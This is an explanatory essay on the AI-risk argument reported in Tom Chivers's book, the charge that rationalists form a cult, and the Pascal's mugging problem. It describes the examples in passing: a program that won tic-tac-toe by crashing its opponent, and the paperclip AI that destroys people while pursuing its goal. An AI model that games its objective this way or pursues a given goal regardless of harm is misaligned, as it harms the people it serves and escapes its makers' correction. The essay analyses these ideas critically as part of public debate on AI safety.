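# Tom Chivers and Julia Galef on Two Objections to AI Risk: The Cult Charge and Pascal's Mugging

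## Chivers's book and the case for AI risk that it reports

Tom Chivers is a British science journalist. His 2019 book *The AI Does Not Hate You* (Weidenfeld & Nicolson) describes a group of people who think artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, and explains why they think so. Later editions are titled *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*. Julia Galef, an American writer and podcaster, helped build one of the group's main institutions.

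AI risk here means the possibility that advanced AI kills people on a global scale or permanently takes control of the future away from them. Critics have long objected that its believers resemble a cult, and that the argument for it is a "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome outweighs every ordinary consideration. Readers need to know the argument before they can judge either objection, and Chivers wrote his book for people who had never encountered it.

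### How Chivers came to the subject

Chivers has a philosophy degree. He spent seven years at the *Telegraph* and three at BuzzFeed before going freelance in 2018, and he has twice won the Royal Statistical Society's award for statistical excellence in journalism. His interest in AI began when he reviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about machines that outthink people, for the *Telegraph*. Chivers saw that Bostrom was worried that a machine might do exactly what its makers told it to do and produce a result nothing like what they wanted. Many reviewers joked about a different danger, Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

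Paul Crowley, who worked at Google and belonged to the circle that took Bostrom's worry seriously, emailed Chivers to say that he had understood it and to suggest more reading. Chivers told the story in Clearer Thinking's *Are you a wamb or a nerd?* (2022), a podcast conversation with its host, Spencer Greenberg. By 2016 he had read most of what the circle had written. That year AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Chivers wrote a BuzzFeed article about it that drew on the circle's ideas. A literary agent read the article and told him he should write a book about these people.

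They were less sure. Chivers flew to California, took a room above a nightclub in Berkeley and tried to get people to talk to him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did most to start the community, refused an interview and would answer only technical questions. Chivers says he did so by email, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in his October 2019 assessment *Book Review*, says it was by Skype. On a Reddit forum where Chivers had introduced himself, one man warned the others to expect a hatchet job. Scott Alexander, author of the blog Slate Star Codex, offered to bet him $1,000, payable to charity, that it would not be one, and a couple of years later the man conceded.

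Alexander was nonetheless guarded with Chivers in person, and Chivers stayed on the edge of the group as what he called a "sympathetic outsider". His limited access affects his portrait of the people more than his account of their argument, because Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Alexander had already published it at great length.

### The rationalist community and Julia Galef

The people in the book call themselves rationalists. They gather around the website LessWrong and related blogs and organisations, try to improve their own reasoning, and often worry about AI. Their use of the word has little to do with the seventeenth-century philosophers. The community's founding text is the Sequences, a long series of essays by Yudkowsky. Chivers told Greenberg that Yudkowsky had set out to explain why AI is a problem, found that he first had to explain what intelligence is, and ended up building a whole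 worldview.

The rationalist community has vague edges. The people at its centre live in shared houses in Berkeley and earn their living inside the community. People at the far edge have read Slate Star Codex a few times and would never call themselves rationalists. A claim about "the rationalists" can therefore be true of the people in the Berkeley houses but false of nearly everybody else.

Galef is much closer to the centre of the rationalist community than Chivers is. She has hosted the podcast *Rationally Speaking* since 2010 and co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012 (Wiblin, 2017, *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational, what EA does wrong*). CFAR is a non-profit that draws on cognitive science to develop methods of reasoning and teaches them in workshops, and Galef was its president until 2016. By 2017 she was studying disagreement among experts for Open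 Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Her 2021 book, *The Scout Mindset*, contrasts "scouts", who want an accurate picture of the world, with "soldiers", who defend what they already believe. When she discusses whether the community is a cult, she is discussing something she helped build, though that doesn't make her wrong about it.

Anna Salamon, another of CFAR's founders, took Chivers through one of its exercises, internal double crux, which he used on his own divided feelings about AI. A crux is the single point on which a belief depends. For example, someone who favours school uniforms only because they believe uniforms reduce bullying should drop the view if they learn that uniforms do not. The exercise looks for cruxes in a disagreement between two sides of one person's mind.

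Galef does not appear to have interviewed Chivers on *Rationally Speaking* in 2019. The podcast directory Podm8 lists other guests for episodes 224 to 243, which ran from January to November that year, and Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of Tom Chivers* lists no 2019 appearance by him on the show. Chivers gives his views in the book and in interviews with other hosts, and Galef gives hers in her own episodes and writing.

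### The argument, premise by premise

Stripped of its stories, the case that Chivers reports has four premises:

1. Machines may come to exceed human intelligence.
2. Intelligence does not fix goals.
3. A system optimises the goal it was given, which may differ from the goal its makers intended.
4. A very capable system that does this could destroy people as a side effect.

**Machines may come to exceed human intelligence.** Chivers cites both past progress and researchers' opinions as evidence. AlphaGo impressed him because Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to win by checking them all. Yudkowsky had argued on Facebook that success at Go therefore required something closer to intuition, and was a better sign of general ability than success at chess. Still, Go is one game with fixed rules, and the match could show only that computers could do something many people had thought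 they couldn't.

Church Times' *Mind of its own* (2019) reports from the book that about a fifth of AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence, a computer able to do every mental task a human can, to end in existential catastrophe, and that they expect such a machine within 50 years. The one-in-five figure deserves caution because a retelling can easily confuse the share of researchers who expect catastrophe with the average probability that researchers give it.

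Outsiders found this premise the easiest to dismiss in 2019. Poole (2019), in *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, described the state of the art as winning at chess and reading some medical scans about as well as people do, a description that is now out of date.

**Intelligence does not fix goals.** Under what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine could have a stupid aim. Many people's first reaction is that such a clever machine would know better. Greenberg put a version of this to Chivers, asking whether a superintelligence would really wreck the world to make a cup of tea. Chivers answered that it might understand perfectly well that nobody wanted that and still not be moved by it, because its makers would have told it to make tea without telling it to care about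 anything else.

The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It gives no reason to think that the machines people build will have bad goals. It matters to the argument because, if it is true, we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine will automatically have good values.

A related question is whether a clever machine might reject a silly goal. Chivers answers with a chapter whose title is a joke about a chess computer, which would hardly win more games if it stopped caring about chess. A machine evaluates every option by its current goals, including the option of changing them, and by that standard changing them nearly always looks worse than keeping them.

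Peter McCluskey, a community member who reviewed the book in Bayesian Investor's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), thinks this works well for a simple AI but less well for one with complicated, human-like aims, where people easily mistake a means for an ultimate end. He questions Chivers's use of Odysseus, who heard the Sirens sing and would have steered onto the rocks. Chivers writes that the song would rewrite Odysseus's utility function, the ranking of outcomes that guides his choices. McCluskey replies that the Sirens may only have deceived him about what would satisfy the desires he already had. If so, the story is an example of false belief rather than a changed goal.

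**A system optimises the goal it was given.** Chivers supports this premise with a real example. Researchers had programs play tic-tac-toe against one another and let them evolve, with the winners surviving into later rounds. One program began placing its moves billions of squares away from the part of the board in use. Its opponent crashed trying to model a board that large, so the first program won by default. The researchers wanted good tic-tac-toe, but they had rewarded any win, including one gained by crashing the opponent.

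This is good evidence that an optimiser will find a route its designers never thought of, and that it needs neither malice nor much intelligence to do so. It does not support the argument's other premises. The program was simple, so its behaviour is not evidence of what goals a superhuman machine would have or whether such a machine will exist. The cheat hurt nobody, and once it happened the researchers could easily see it and change the rules. The argument depends on that remedy being unavailable when the system is far more capable than its makers.

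Chivers also points to YouTube. He says its recommendation system, which is built to get clicks or attention, led viewers towards ever more radical videos that neither society nor the company wanted. This example extends the premise from the laboratory to a product used by much of the world. It is weaker evidence than the tic-tac-toe case, though, because it assumes a disputable claim about how the recommendations affected viewers. The company may also have got roughly what it asked for while the public was harmed, which would be a familiar complaint about business rather than a failure of programming.

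**A very capable system could destroy people as a side effect.** In the best-known illustration, a superintelligent AI runs a paperclip factory, and its owners tell it to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no reason to care about anything else that people value, so it keeps turning material into paperclips until they cover the Earth.

The story shows how the premises fit together and that the disaster requires no hatred. Because it is a thought experiment, it cannot show that the disaster is likely. It assumes, without arguing for it, that a supremely intelligent machine could keep so foolish an aim. It also starts with an AI that nobody can switch off, and does not explain how the AI got into that position, which is what a sceptic would most want to know.

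McCluskey found the same gap in the book, writing that Chivers gives only vague hints about why other AIs could not stop one bad one. Many leading rationalists believe that the first system past some threshold, perhaps human-level ability, would gain a decisive advantage over all its rivals, which McCluskey calls controversial. This belief is linked to the idea of a very fast takeoff, in which an AI quickly improves from roughly human ability to far beyond it, though he thinks the belief could hold without one. If it is wrong, a paperclip-making AI would face other powerful systems with different goals, and the harm it caused as a side effect might fall far short of extinction.

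Chivers took his title from Yudkowsky's short version of this last step. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Aaronson draws a comparison with the mammoth and the moa, a giant flightless bird of New Zealand, which humans wiped out while pursuing other things, not from spite. The comparison makes indifference feel as dangerous as hostility, as Yudkowsky's sentence is meant to, but it too assumes a great difference in power.

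Chivers says that each of these ideas is easy to understand and hard to dispute on its own, and that people balk only at the conclusion, because it sounds like science fiction. A better reason to hesitate is that the conclusion needs all four premises to be true. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives the first premise a probability of 0.8, and each later one a probability of 0.8 if those before it are true. The probability that all four are true is then 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. So someone can find every step persuasive and still think the conclusion more likely false than true, but far too probable to ignore.

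Chivers himself concludes that the danger is plausible and open to debate, but he did not always feel so detached about it. A Google engineer told him, "I don't expect your children to die of old age", and at one point in his research he was in tears.

### How accurate reviewers found the book

McCluskey is well placed to check Chivers's work because he has been mostly an insider since 2012 and knows many of the people it describes. He generally avoids books by science writers, and was surprised by how much Chivers had read and how careful Chivers was to write only about what he understood. McCluskey repeatedly thought "that's close, but not quite right", and he often blamed the rationalists for explaining themselves badly.

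Some of McCluskey's corrections are substantive. Chivers calls the rationalists thoroughgoing utilitarians, people who judge acts by the total welfare they produce. McCluskey says that most leading rationalists do judge acts by their consequences, but avoid committing to a theory as specific as utilitarianism and are open about being unsure which moral theory is right. He also thinks Chivers noticed too little of CFAR, and estimates that the exercise with Salamon is perhaps 3% of what it teaches.

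McCluskey also criticizes a proposal that Chivers reports from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, for treaties under which governments and companies would submit advanced AI designs to outside scrutiny before switching them on. Chivers mentions that firms might lie. McCluskey sees a larger weakness, which is that the plan is designed for a handful of launches, like the first moon landing, whereas software developers may try a new version every day, too many for inspectors to examine.

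Aaronson calls the book "a triumph". He thinks Chivers is nearly the only outsider writing about the rationalists who asks whether their ideas are true or false, rather than whether they are quirky or offensive. He expects critics to say that Chivers understands the community so well that he must secretly belong to it, and replies that Chivers repeatedly challenges the people he meets with objections that, if sound, would refute their worldview. Aaronson is hardly a neutral judge. Chivers recounts, with evident sympathy, a 2014 online row in which bloggers attacked Aaronson, and describes him as a member of the community, though for years Aaronson had not called himself one.

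Steven Poole, who had no such ties, was less enthusiastic. He found the book "pleasantly journalistic if rather dishevelled" and preferred a new one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which he thought was better reasoned and more orderly. He was criticising how Chivers's book was put together, which doesn't contradict the insiders, who mostly agreed that Chivers had described their beliefs correctly. Their agreement doesn't show that those beliefs are true. Aaronson praised the book but ended his review still not knowing whether a misaligned AI would threaten civilisation in his lifetime, or even within 500 years.

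## Whether the rationalist community is a cult, and what would follow

For years Aaronson kept his distance from the rationalists, partly because he was repelled by what he saw as their "cultier aspects". He toyed with renaming his blog "More Wrong", a joke about LessWrong. Many other people have had the same reaction to the community, and some take it as a reason to dismiss the community's beliefs about AI.

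The word "cult" runs together three claims that need different evidence:

1. The community has the structure of a cult, with a leader whom nobody may question, isolation from outsiders, a high price for leaving, and control over members' money or sex lives.
2. Members defer to one another, so their agreement about AI is weak evidence that they are right.
3. Their belief about AI is false, because a cult holds it.

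One of these can be true without the others. Specialists in a small academic field may defer heavily to one another even though nobody controls their money, and a cult that predicts a flood may happen to be right.

### The charge in Chivers's book

Among the critics Chivers interviewed, Andrew Sabisky called the community a "sex cult" and David Gerard called it a "money-spinning cult", according to a reader's review of the book on Goodreads. The sexual version of the charge rests on polyamory, the practice of having several romantic relationships with everyone's knowledge. Chivers told Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that he could hardly leave polyamory out, because it is a real feature of the community. Greenberg answered that it is much more common there than in most places, but that only a minority of members practise it. Since most members don't, polyamory is poor evidence that anybody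 controls their sex lives.

Chivers answers the wider charge with an idea from Scott Alexander, the "noncentral fallacy", which means condemning something that technically belongs to a category for faults that only typical members have. For example, someone might oppose a statue of Martin Luther King because he was a criminal. King did break laws when he protested against segregation, but people disapprove of criminals because criminals prey on others, and King did not. Chivers thinks the word "cult" misleads in the same way. The rationalists have strange beliefs and revered writers, as cults do, but people fear cults because cults trap and exploit their members.

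Greenberg gave a similar explanation of the label in a different episode of Clearer Thinking. He guessed that people associate five to ten traits with cults and start to find a group "cult-y" once it has three or four. The first trait on his list is strongly held beliefs that differ from the surrounding society's, which he says the rationalists obviously have.

Checklists like this seldom win over people who already distrust a group. The LessWrong essay *no rationalism is not a cult* suggests that outsiders don't feel bound by formal definitions, and that a group that argues about them reminds people of multi-level marketing schemes that claim to be technically legitimate businesses. Chivers's reply also depends on whether the harmful features really are missing, which no definition can establish. Galef does not appear to have publicly answered the charge.

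### Why a true charge would not make the belief false

Even if the critics are right about the community's structure, it would be a genetic fallacy to conclude that its belief about AI is false. A genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim false only because of where it came from. Whether a very capable machine would pursue a goal that harms people depends on how such machines work, not on whether LessWrong exists.

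The futurist David Wood, who shares the worry about AI, noticed that critics of this worry often change the subject in this way. In *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World*, Wood (2019) describes people who first argue that superintelligence is far off or easy to control, and then add that those who fear it are egotistical, or are only philosophers, physicists or business people. He treats the cult charge as the extreme version of this personal criticism. A lack of expertise is a fair reason to give less weight to someone's unsupported opinion, but it does not refute an argument that readers can check for themselves.

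The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* takes the same approach to a later book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The reviewer resists discussing the author or the cultural moment, because the only question that matters about a book predicting everyone's death is whether the prediction is correct.

Poole asks whether the rationalists are just another movement awaiting the end of the world, or a "sex cult", and answers that we might need to take them seriously even if they are. He compares AI to a large asteroid, which is unlikely to hit the Earth but could cause extinction if it did.

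Poole is right that the character of the people giving a warning can't settle whether it is true. But we know about asteroids from craters and telescopes, so nobody has to trust a peculiar group of people to believe in them. We have no such evidence of superintelligent machines, so readers who can't assess the argument themselves must rely on the judgement of people who have studied it. They therefore have good reason to care how those people formed their opinions.

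### Whether the community has a cult's structure

Observers disagree about who the cult's leader would be. Yudkowsky is the obvious candidate because he wrote the Sequences. Aaronson jokingly names Alexander, whose constant doubts make him "perhaps the least culty cult leader in human history". The interviewer in Noahpinion's *Julia Galef* would pick Galef.

Members also question Yudkowsky on AI, the subject he cares about most. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's critical review of his book with Soares, is by a writer who also seriously worries about superintelligent AI. The reviewer says the intelligence explosion, or very fast takeoff, is probably the most controversial premise among people who share that worry. Robin Hanson, an economist and one of the community's central figures, told Chivers that the rationalists were so full of themselves that they tried to reinvent everything, including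 wikis and romantic relationships. One reader thought this was the strongest criticism in Chivers's book.

Leaving the rationalist community seems fairly easy, at least for people on its edges. The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* describes the "postrationalists", a loose online subculture of people who became disillusioned with rationalism or related movements and now say so openly. Someone whose job, home and friends are all inside a Berkeley group house would lose much more by leaving.

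Chivers told Greenberg what the community was like for an outsider. He expected small talk at the meetups, but people ordered pizza and went straight to AI risk, or to whether we live in a simulation, and his nervous jokes fell flat. At one 90-minute meeting in London, members spent about two-thirds of the time agreeing on rules for who could speak. When Chivers gave two incompatible reasons for writing his book, the researcher Katja Grace asked him which one he meant. Buck Shlegeris, a young AI safety researcher, told him that a book on the subject could be good, and that he would be confident it would be if he could jump into Chivers's body and write it himself.

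Chivers decided that rationalists cared more about being correct than about social harmony, and he got used to it. He connected this trait with "decoupling", the habit of considering a claim apart from its associations. The biologist Richard Dawkins, for instance, separated the question of whether eugenics would work from the question of whether it would be acceptable, and many people were outraged. Chivers thinks rationalists get into similar trouble without expecting it, which explains their fear of journalists. The same habit makes them willing to follow a strange idea to its conclusion. He expects them to be wrong a lot of the time, but thinks a society without people like them would miss some big problems.

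Cult recruiters have good reason to flatter a guest, so people who point out his contradictions to his face are not behaving like recruiters. That doesn't prove they would contradict a leader. Aaronson's experience is some evidence that they would, since he found that rationalists relish challenges to their views. But he and Chivers both liked the people they were describing, and Chivers saw little of their private lives.

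### The Ziz group and other harmful subgroups

The most serious evidence of cult-like behaviour emerged after Chivers's book came out, and concerns a small group of vegan anarchists around a blogger who uses the name Ziz. Ozy Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), links the group to six violent deaths, which Borella (2025) dates to 2022 and 2025. Leslie recounts that members got into a gun battle in Vermont that killed a Border Patrol agent and one of their own, and that someone shot dead another member's parents in their Pennsylvania home. Another victim, Curtis Lind, was the main witness in a criminal case against several members.

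Scholars of abusive groups often treat the groups' beliefs as a cover for the real means of control, such as threats, isolation and lack of sleep. Brennan, a rationalist who interviewed ten people connected with several such groups, thinks the beliefs did more of the damage. For years the Ziz group had argued for an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, under which a person should always escalate when threatened. The man accused of murdering Lind seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog, so it is hard to see who could have coerced him.

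Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. Two others did serious harm:

- **Black Lotus** was a camp at the Burning Man festival that built a philosophy partly out of a roleplaying game. Its leader supposedly understood the philosophy best, which gave him great power over the others. When a follower objected to his conduct, he would consult several others and send whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector.
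- **Leverage Research** was an organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. It had no single villain. Researchers lived together, dated one another and relied on the organisation for meals, housing and therapy. They put one another through marathon "debugging" sessions meant to fix their minds, and many came to believe in the occult.

These groups had much of a cult's structure, including isolation and, at Leverage, a way of life that left some people helpless when they quit. Brennan nonetheless calls the wider community "remarkably functional". Residents of Benton House, the first rationalist group house, were just as earnest about saving the world, but they remember learning to drive and getting programming jobs. CFAR, the organisation Galef co-founded, mostly tests new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and it dropped those that did not seem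 to leave people better off. Brennan says that Yudkowsky avoids community-building, discourages isolation, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction.

Brennan's sources included former partners and other personal connections. These ties made the interviews unusually frank, but they may also have made Brennan kinder to the community as a whole.

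The Ziz group is tiny compared with the wider rationalist community, which supports distinguishing the subgroups from everybody else. LessWrong has more than 170,000 registered users, according to the student newspaper M-A Chronicle. *most smart and skilled people are outside of the ea* gives 64,000 subscribers for the Reddit forum devoted to Alexander's blog and 7,500 for LessWrong's, but warns that a subscriber is not necessarily a member.

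A Goodreads reviewer made a statistical defence of the community in 2019, before the killings. If 100,000 people visit LessWrong in a month and 1% of people are sociopaths, the site has 1,000 sociopathic visitors. If 99% of visitors never comment, about ten of the sociopaths still do. A hostile writer could make any large group look evil by describing its few sociopaths.

This explains why a large community will contain some dangerous people, but not why several of its subgroups went wrong in similar ways. Brennan's interviewees pointed to causes within the community. Several said that the Sequences supply the raw material for a cult, because they seem to offer readers a way to think better than everyone else and join a small elite that shapes the future. People who expect AI to cause human extinction and lack the skills to prevent it may attach themselves to any project that claims to help.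 In the worst groups, even an argument about the dishes could seem to matter to the fate of the world.

The journalist Max Read therefore has a serious case when he argues, in a podcast listed on Play Podcasts, that rationalism created the environment for a cult that killed people. This differs from the charge Chivers answered, because a community can produce dangerous offshoots without controlling its ordinary members. Leslie reports that most rationalists are appalled by the Ziz group. To show that rationalists produce unusually many such groups, Read would need to compare them with communities of similar size and age. Brennan does not supply that comparison, and one of Brennan's interviewees suspects that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only more interesting to read about.

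### How much the members' agreement is worth

A community with no cult leader can still have a problem with deference. Brennan quotes Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both the Ziz group and Leverage. Taylor says rationalists learn to distrust ordinary experts and work things out for themselves, but some can't do this well. "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities," she says.

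One of the people Chivers interviewed had a related fear, that people in the community had such similar personalities that they could all adopt a "bad meme", an infectious false idea, without realising it. He compared them to a field of identical plants, which a single virus can wipe out. When Chivers asked whether the worry about AI was a bad meme, the man wasn't sure.

Suppose a competent judge is twice as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. If three judges endorse the claim independently, the odds in its favour increase by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If two of them merely copied the first, the odds only double. An outsider who was impressed by the rationalists' agreement should therefore become less confident on learning how much they copy from one another, but this discovery is no reason to think the claim less likely than it seemed before any of them spoke.

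Chivers discussed a similar idea with Greenberg, which the writer Kevin Simler calls "crony beliefs". A business in a corrupt town might hire most of its staff to do useful work, but hire one man because he is the mayor's nephew. Likewise, people hold some beliefs because they help them deal with the world, and others because they please their friends. Chivers pointed out that a belief can serve both purposes and still be true. He liked Simler's suggestion that the rationalists partly escape the problem by rewarding people for reasoning well and admitting mistakes. He didn't know whether this worked, and admitted that his hope that it did might also be a crony belief.

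Aaronson grew closer to the community partly because its members supported him in the 2014 row, though he concedes that their support was no evidence about whether anyone would build a dangerous AI. A commenter on his review objected that such support was a poor reason to join an intellectual movement. But Aaronson also cited research that interested him and progress in machine learning, and he still hadn't accepted the community's conclusion about AI.

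The science writer Adam Becker makes a criticism that would apply even if the community were not a cult. According to Lawfare, his 2025 book attacks the belief that technology can cure all ills and deliver an "immortal future in space" with limitless energy. Becker says the people who hold this belief drew their ideas from analytic philosophy and science fiction, and that they form a sprawling community, centred on the Bay Area, whose members constantly argue with one another. He thinks accepting physical limits would show us our real political choices and make us face problems that these people would rather wish away.

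Becker's criticism weakens the defence that rationalists love an argument, because people can argue all day without testing an assumption they share. Those who fear superintelligence and those who long for it both assume that machines could become powerful enough to remake the world, so they don't test that assumption when they argue with each other. If they absorbed it from science fiction, their agreement is very weak evidence for it, though it could still be true. Physical limits would be a direct argument against it, but only if they took effect before machines became dangerous. A machine doesn't need limitless energy or a colony in space to outwit people, so the limits that rule out the immortal future Becker criticises might not remove the danger.

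### Who worries without belonging

One way to correct for deference is to look for people who share the worry but don't rely on the community for friends or income. In 2019 Poole found one in Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading textbook on AI, and described him as "not among the cultists". Russell had the expertise to spot a technical mistake in the argument, and his reputation didn't depend on the rationalists.

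The worry has since spread much further. Polls have repeatedly found that many Americans fear AI could threaten human survival. In an October 2023 speech, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he thought this unlikely and told people not to lose sleep over it. The following month China joined the United States, Britain and other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, intended or not.

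A cult's hold over its members can't explain any of this. Officials in London and Beijing do not need the approval of people in Berkeley. But none of it proves that the belief is true, and the three examples are not equally good evidence. Most people who answer a poll have not studied the argument, and people can worry about a danger they think very unlikely. Sunak's speech and the declaration probably drew on expert advice, but governments also have political reasons to call for control over a powerful technology, and a country can sign a warning about catastrophic harm without expecting extinction.

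Some of this agreement may also come from the same few writers. Aaronson says Chivers's book credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with making AI risk a subject for Bill Gates, Elon Musk and government officials. In *conversation among cade metz michael vassar jessica taylor*, an email exchange from August 2025, one correspondent describes a book that the reporter Cade Metz was writing about the rationalists' influence on the people behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If Metz is right about that influence, warnings from those companies are not fully independent of the community, and neither are warnings from ministers they have briefed.

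But people can learn an argument from someone without taking their word for it. An AI researcher who first read about the idea in Bostrom's book can still test it against what they know about how the systems work. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to a few people who could have found a flaw in the argument, and would have lost nothing by saying so, than to many more who have only heard the conclusion.

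## What a Pascal's mugging is and why it troubles expected-value reasoning

A critic who has nothing against the rationalists as people may still object to their expected-value reasoning and call their case for worrying about AI risk a Pascal's mugging. The name comes from a puzzle that philosophers have not solved.

### Expected value and Pascal's wager

The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. *Expected Value Fanaticism* (Kosonen, 2025) compares two charities. Charity A will certainly save one life. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 99% chance of saving nobody. B's expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10 lives, compared with one for A, so someone who maximises expected value gives to B.

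Much of the rule's appeal comes from how well it works over many repeated choices. If 1,000 donors each make this choice separately and all pick B, about ten of their gifts will succeed and save some 10,000 people, whereas A would have saved 1,000. But Kosonen also imagines a Charity Z, with a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people. Its expected value is again 10 lives, yet even if a trillion donors chose it, they would almost certainly save nobody.

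Decision theorists usually measure value as "utility", a number for how good or bad an outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes maximising expected utility as the prevailing theory of rational choice, and lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to it.

Pascal's wager is the oldest famous case of infinite value. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, thought reason could not settle whether God exists, but people should bet on God anyway. A believer loses some earthly pleasures if wrong and gains eternity in heaven if right. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite reward, gives an infinite expected value, which no finite pleasure can match.

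Several objections to the wager depend on that infinity. There might be a god who admits only atheists to heaven, which would give disbelief an infinite expected value too. Half of infinity is still infinity, so tossing a coin to decide whether to believe has the same expected value as believing. One may also doubt that anything has infinite value.

A Pascal's mugging removes these objections by making the payoff vast but finite. Half of a finite number is smaller than the whole, so probabilities matter again. Two opposite possibilities cancel only if they balance exactly. If one is even slightly more likely, that difference multiplied by a vast payoff can outweigh everything else.

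### The stranger and the wallet

Chivers, who sometimes wonders whether AI safety research involves a Pascal's mugging, explains the idea with an example. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return it tomorrow with ten times as much money in it. You refuse, so he raises the offer to a billion times as much, then a trillion. Eventually he names a reward so large that the bet has a positive expected value, however little you trust him.

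Let *w* be the money in the wallet, *p* the probability that he keeps his word and *k* the multiple he promises. Keeping the wallet is worth *w*. Handing it over has an expected value of *p* × *k* × *w*, which is greater than *w* whenever *k* is greater than 1/*p*. If you think the chance that he is honest is one in a trillion, handing it over has the higher expected value whenever he promises more than a trillion times your money. If he promises two trillion times, handing over £50 has an expected return of £100, although you will almost certainly lose the £50.

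This calculation assumes that *p* stays the same as *k* grows, or at least falls more slowly than *k* rises. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a short comic dialogue, the victim is Pascal himself, who has 10 livres in his wallet and sees the problem at once. He thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will bring him 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he will bring 20,000, because he doubts the man has that much. If the probability falls tenfold whenever the promise grows tenfold, raising the promise never improves the bet.

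Money also has diminishing returns, so an extra £50 matters less to a millionaire than to a poor person. Suppose you own £10,000 in all and, as is common in models of this effect, your utility is the natural logarithm of your wealth. Losing £50 would lower your utility by about 0.005 units. Receiving £50 trillion, a trillion times the wallet's contents, would raise it by about 22 units, but keeping the £50 is worth over 200 million times as much as a one-in-a-trillion chance of that gain. To make the bet worthwhile, the mugger would have to promise a sum about two billion digits long. No such sum could buy anything, so the puzzle is easy to dismiss when the payoff is money.

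### Why Yudkowsky and Bostrom count lives and happy days

Lives do not have diminishing returns in the same obvious way, since one person's death seems just as bad when many others have died. In *Pascal's Mugging*, the post that named the problem, Yudkowsky (2007) therefore imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people in a computer simulation.

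The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. The number in the threat has one more arrow and is far larger still.

Yudkowsky chose a number like 3↑↑↑↑3 because it is huge but takes very little space to write down. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, assigns a hypothesis a starting probability that halves with each extra binary digit in the shortest program that describes it. If an extra arrow adds ten digits to the program, the probability falls by a factor of about 1,000, while the number of threatened lives grows by a factor too large to write out. Magic powers take a long program to describe, so the threat starts out very improbable, but its probability is still far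 greater than 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3.

A commenter asked why refusing to pay would make the deaths more likely than paying would. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. With stakes this large, even a tiny tendency to do so is enough to give paying the higher expected value.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay the mugger, but he admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain what was wrong with the argument. He worried about building an AI that calculated in this way. A person would dismiss the mugger, but such an AI would have no reason to, and might sacrifice the Earth because of a threat that somebody had made as a joke.

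In Bostrom's version, Pascal values his 10 livres at one happy day, or 1 "Util", and considers 2,000 happy days exactly twice as good as 1,000. The mugger, now claiming to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension, asks how likely it is that he has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. After hearing this answer, the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days for the 10 livres. Pascal's expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 Utils, compared with the 1 Util he would give up.

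The mugger asks for the probability before he names the reward, so Pascal can't lower the probability as the reward grows, which was how he had objected when they were talking about money. Pascal then says that he has doubts about infinite values. The mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over the wallet.

### Three replies and what they cost

One reply is to cap utility, so that no outcome can count for more than some fixed amount. If Pascal's cap were a quadrillion Utils, the mugger's best possible offer would have an expected value of 0.1 Util, and Pascal could keep his wallet. But as Kosonen points out, a very high cap still allows verdicts that look absurd. With a cap of 10¹⁸ Utils, Pascal would still have to hand over his wallet.

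A lower cap creates a different problem, which Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate with a coin toss in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Option A gives ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of ten billion years is already very close to the cap, a person must choose A, giving up a chance of vastly more happy life to avoid the risk of one extra second of misery.

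They also object that the value of helping people would depend on events that have nothing to do with them. If enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, the universe might already be near the cap, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would add very little value. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) briefly notes the same drawback, that the value of an extra happy life would depend on how many others there were.

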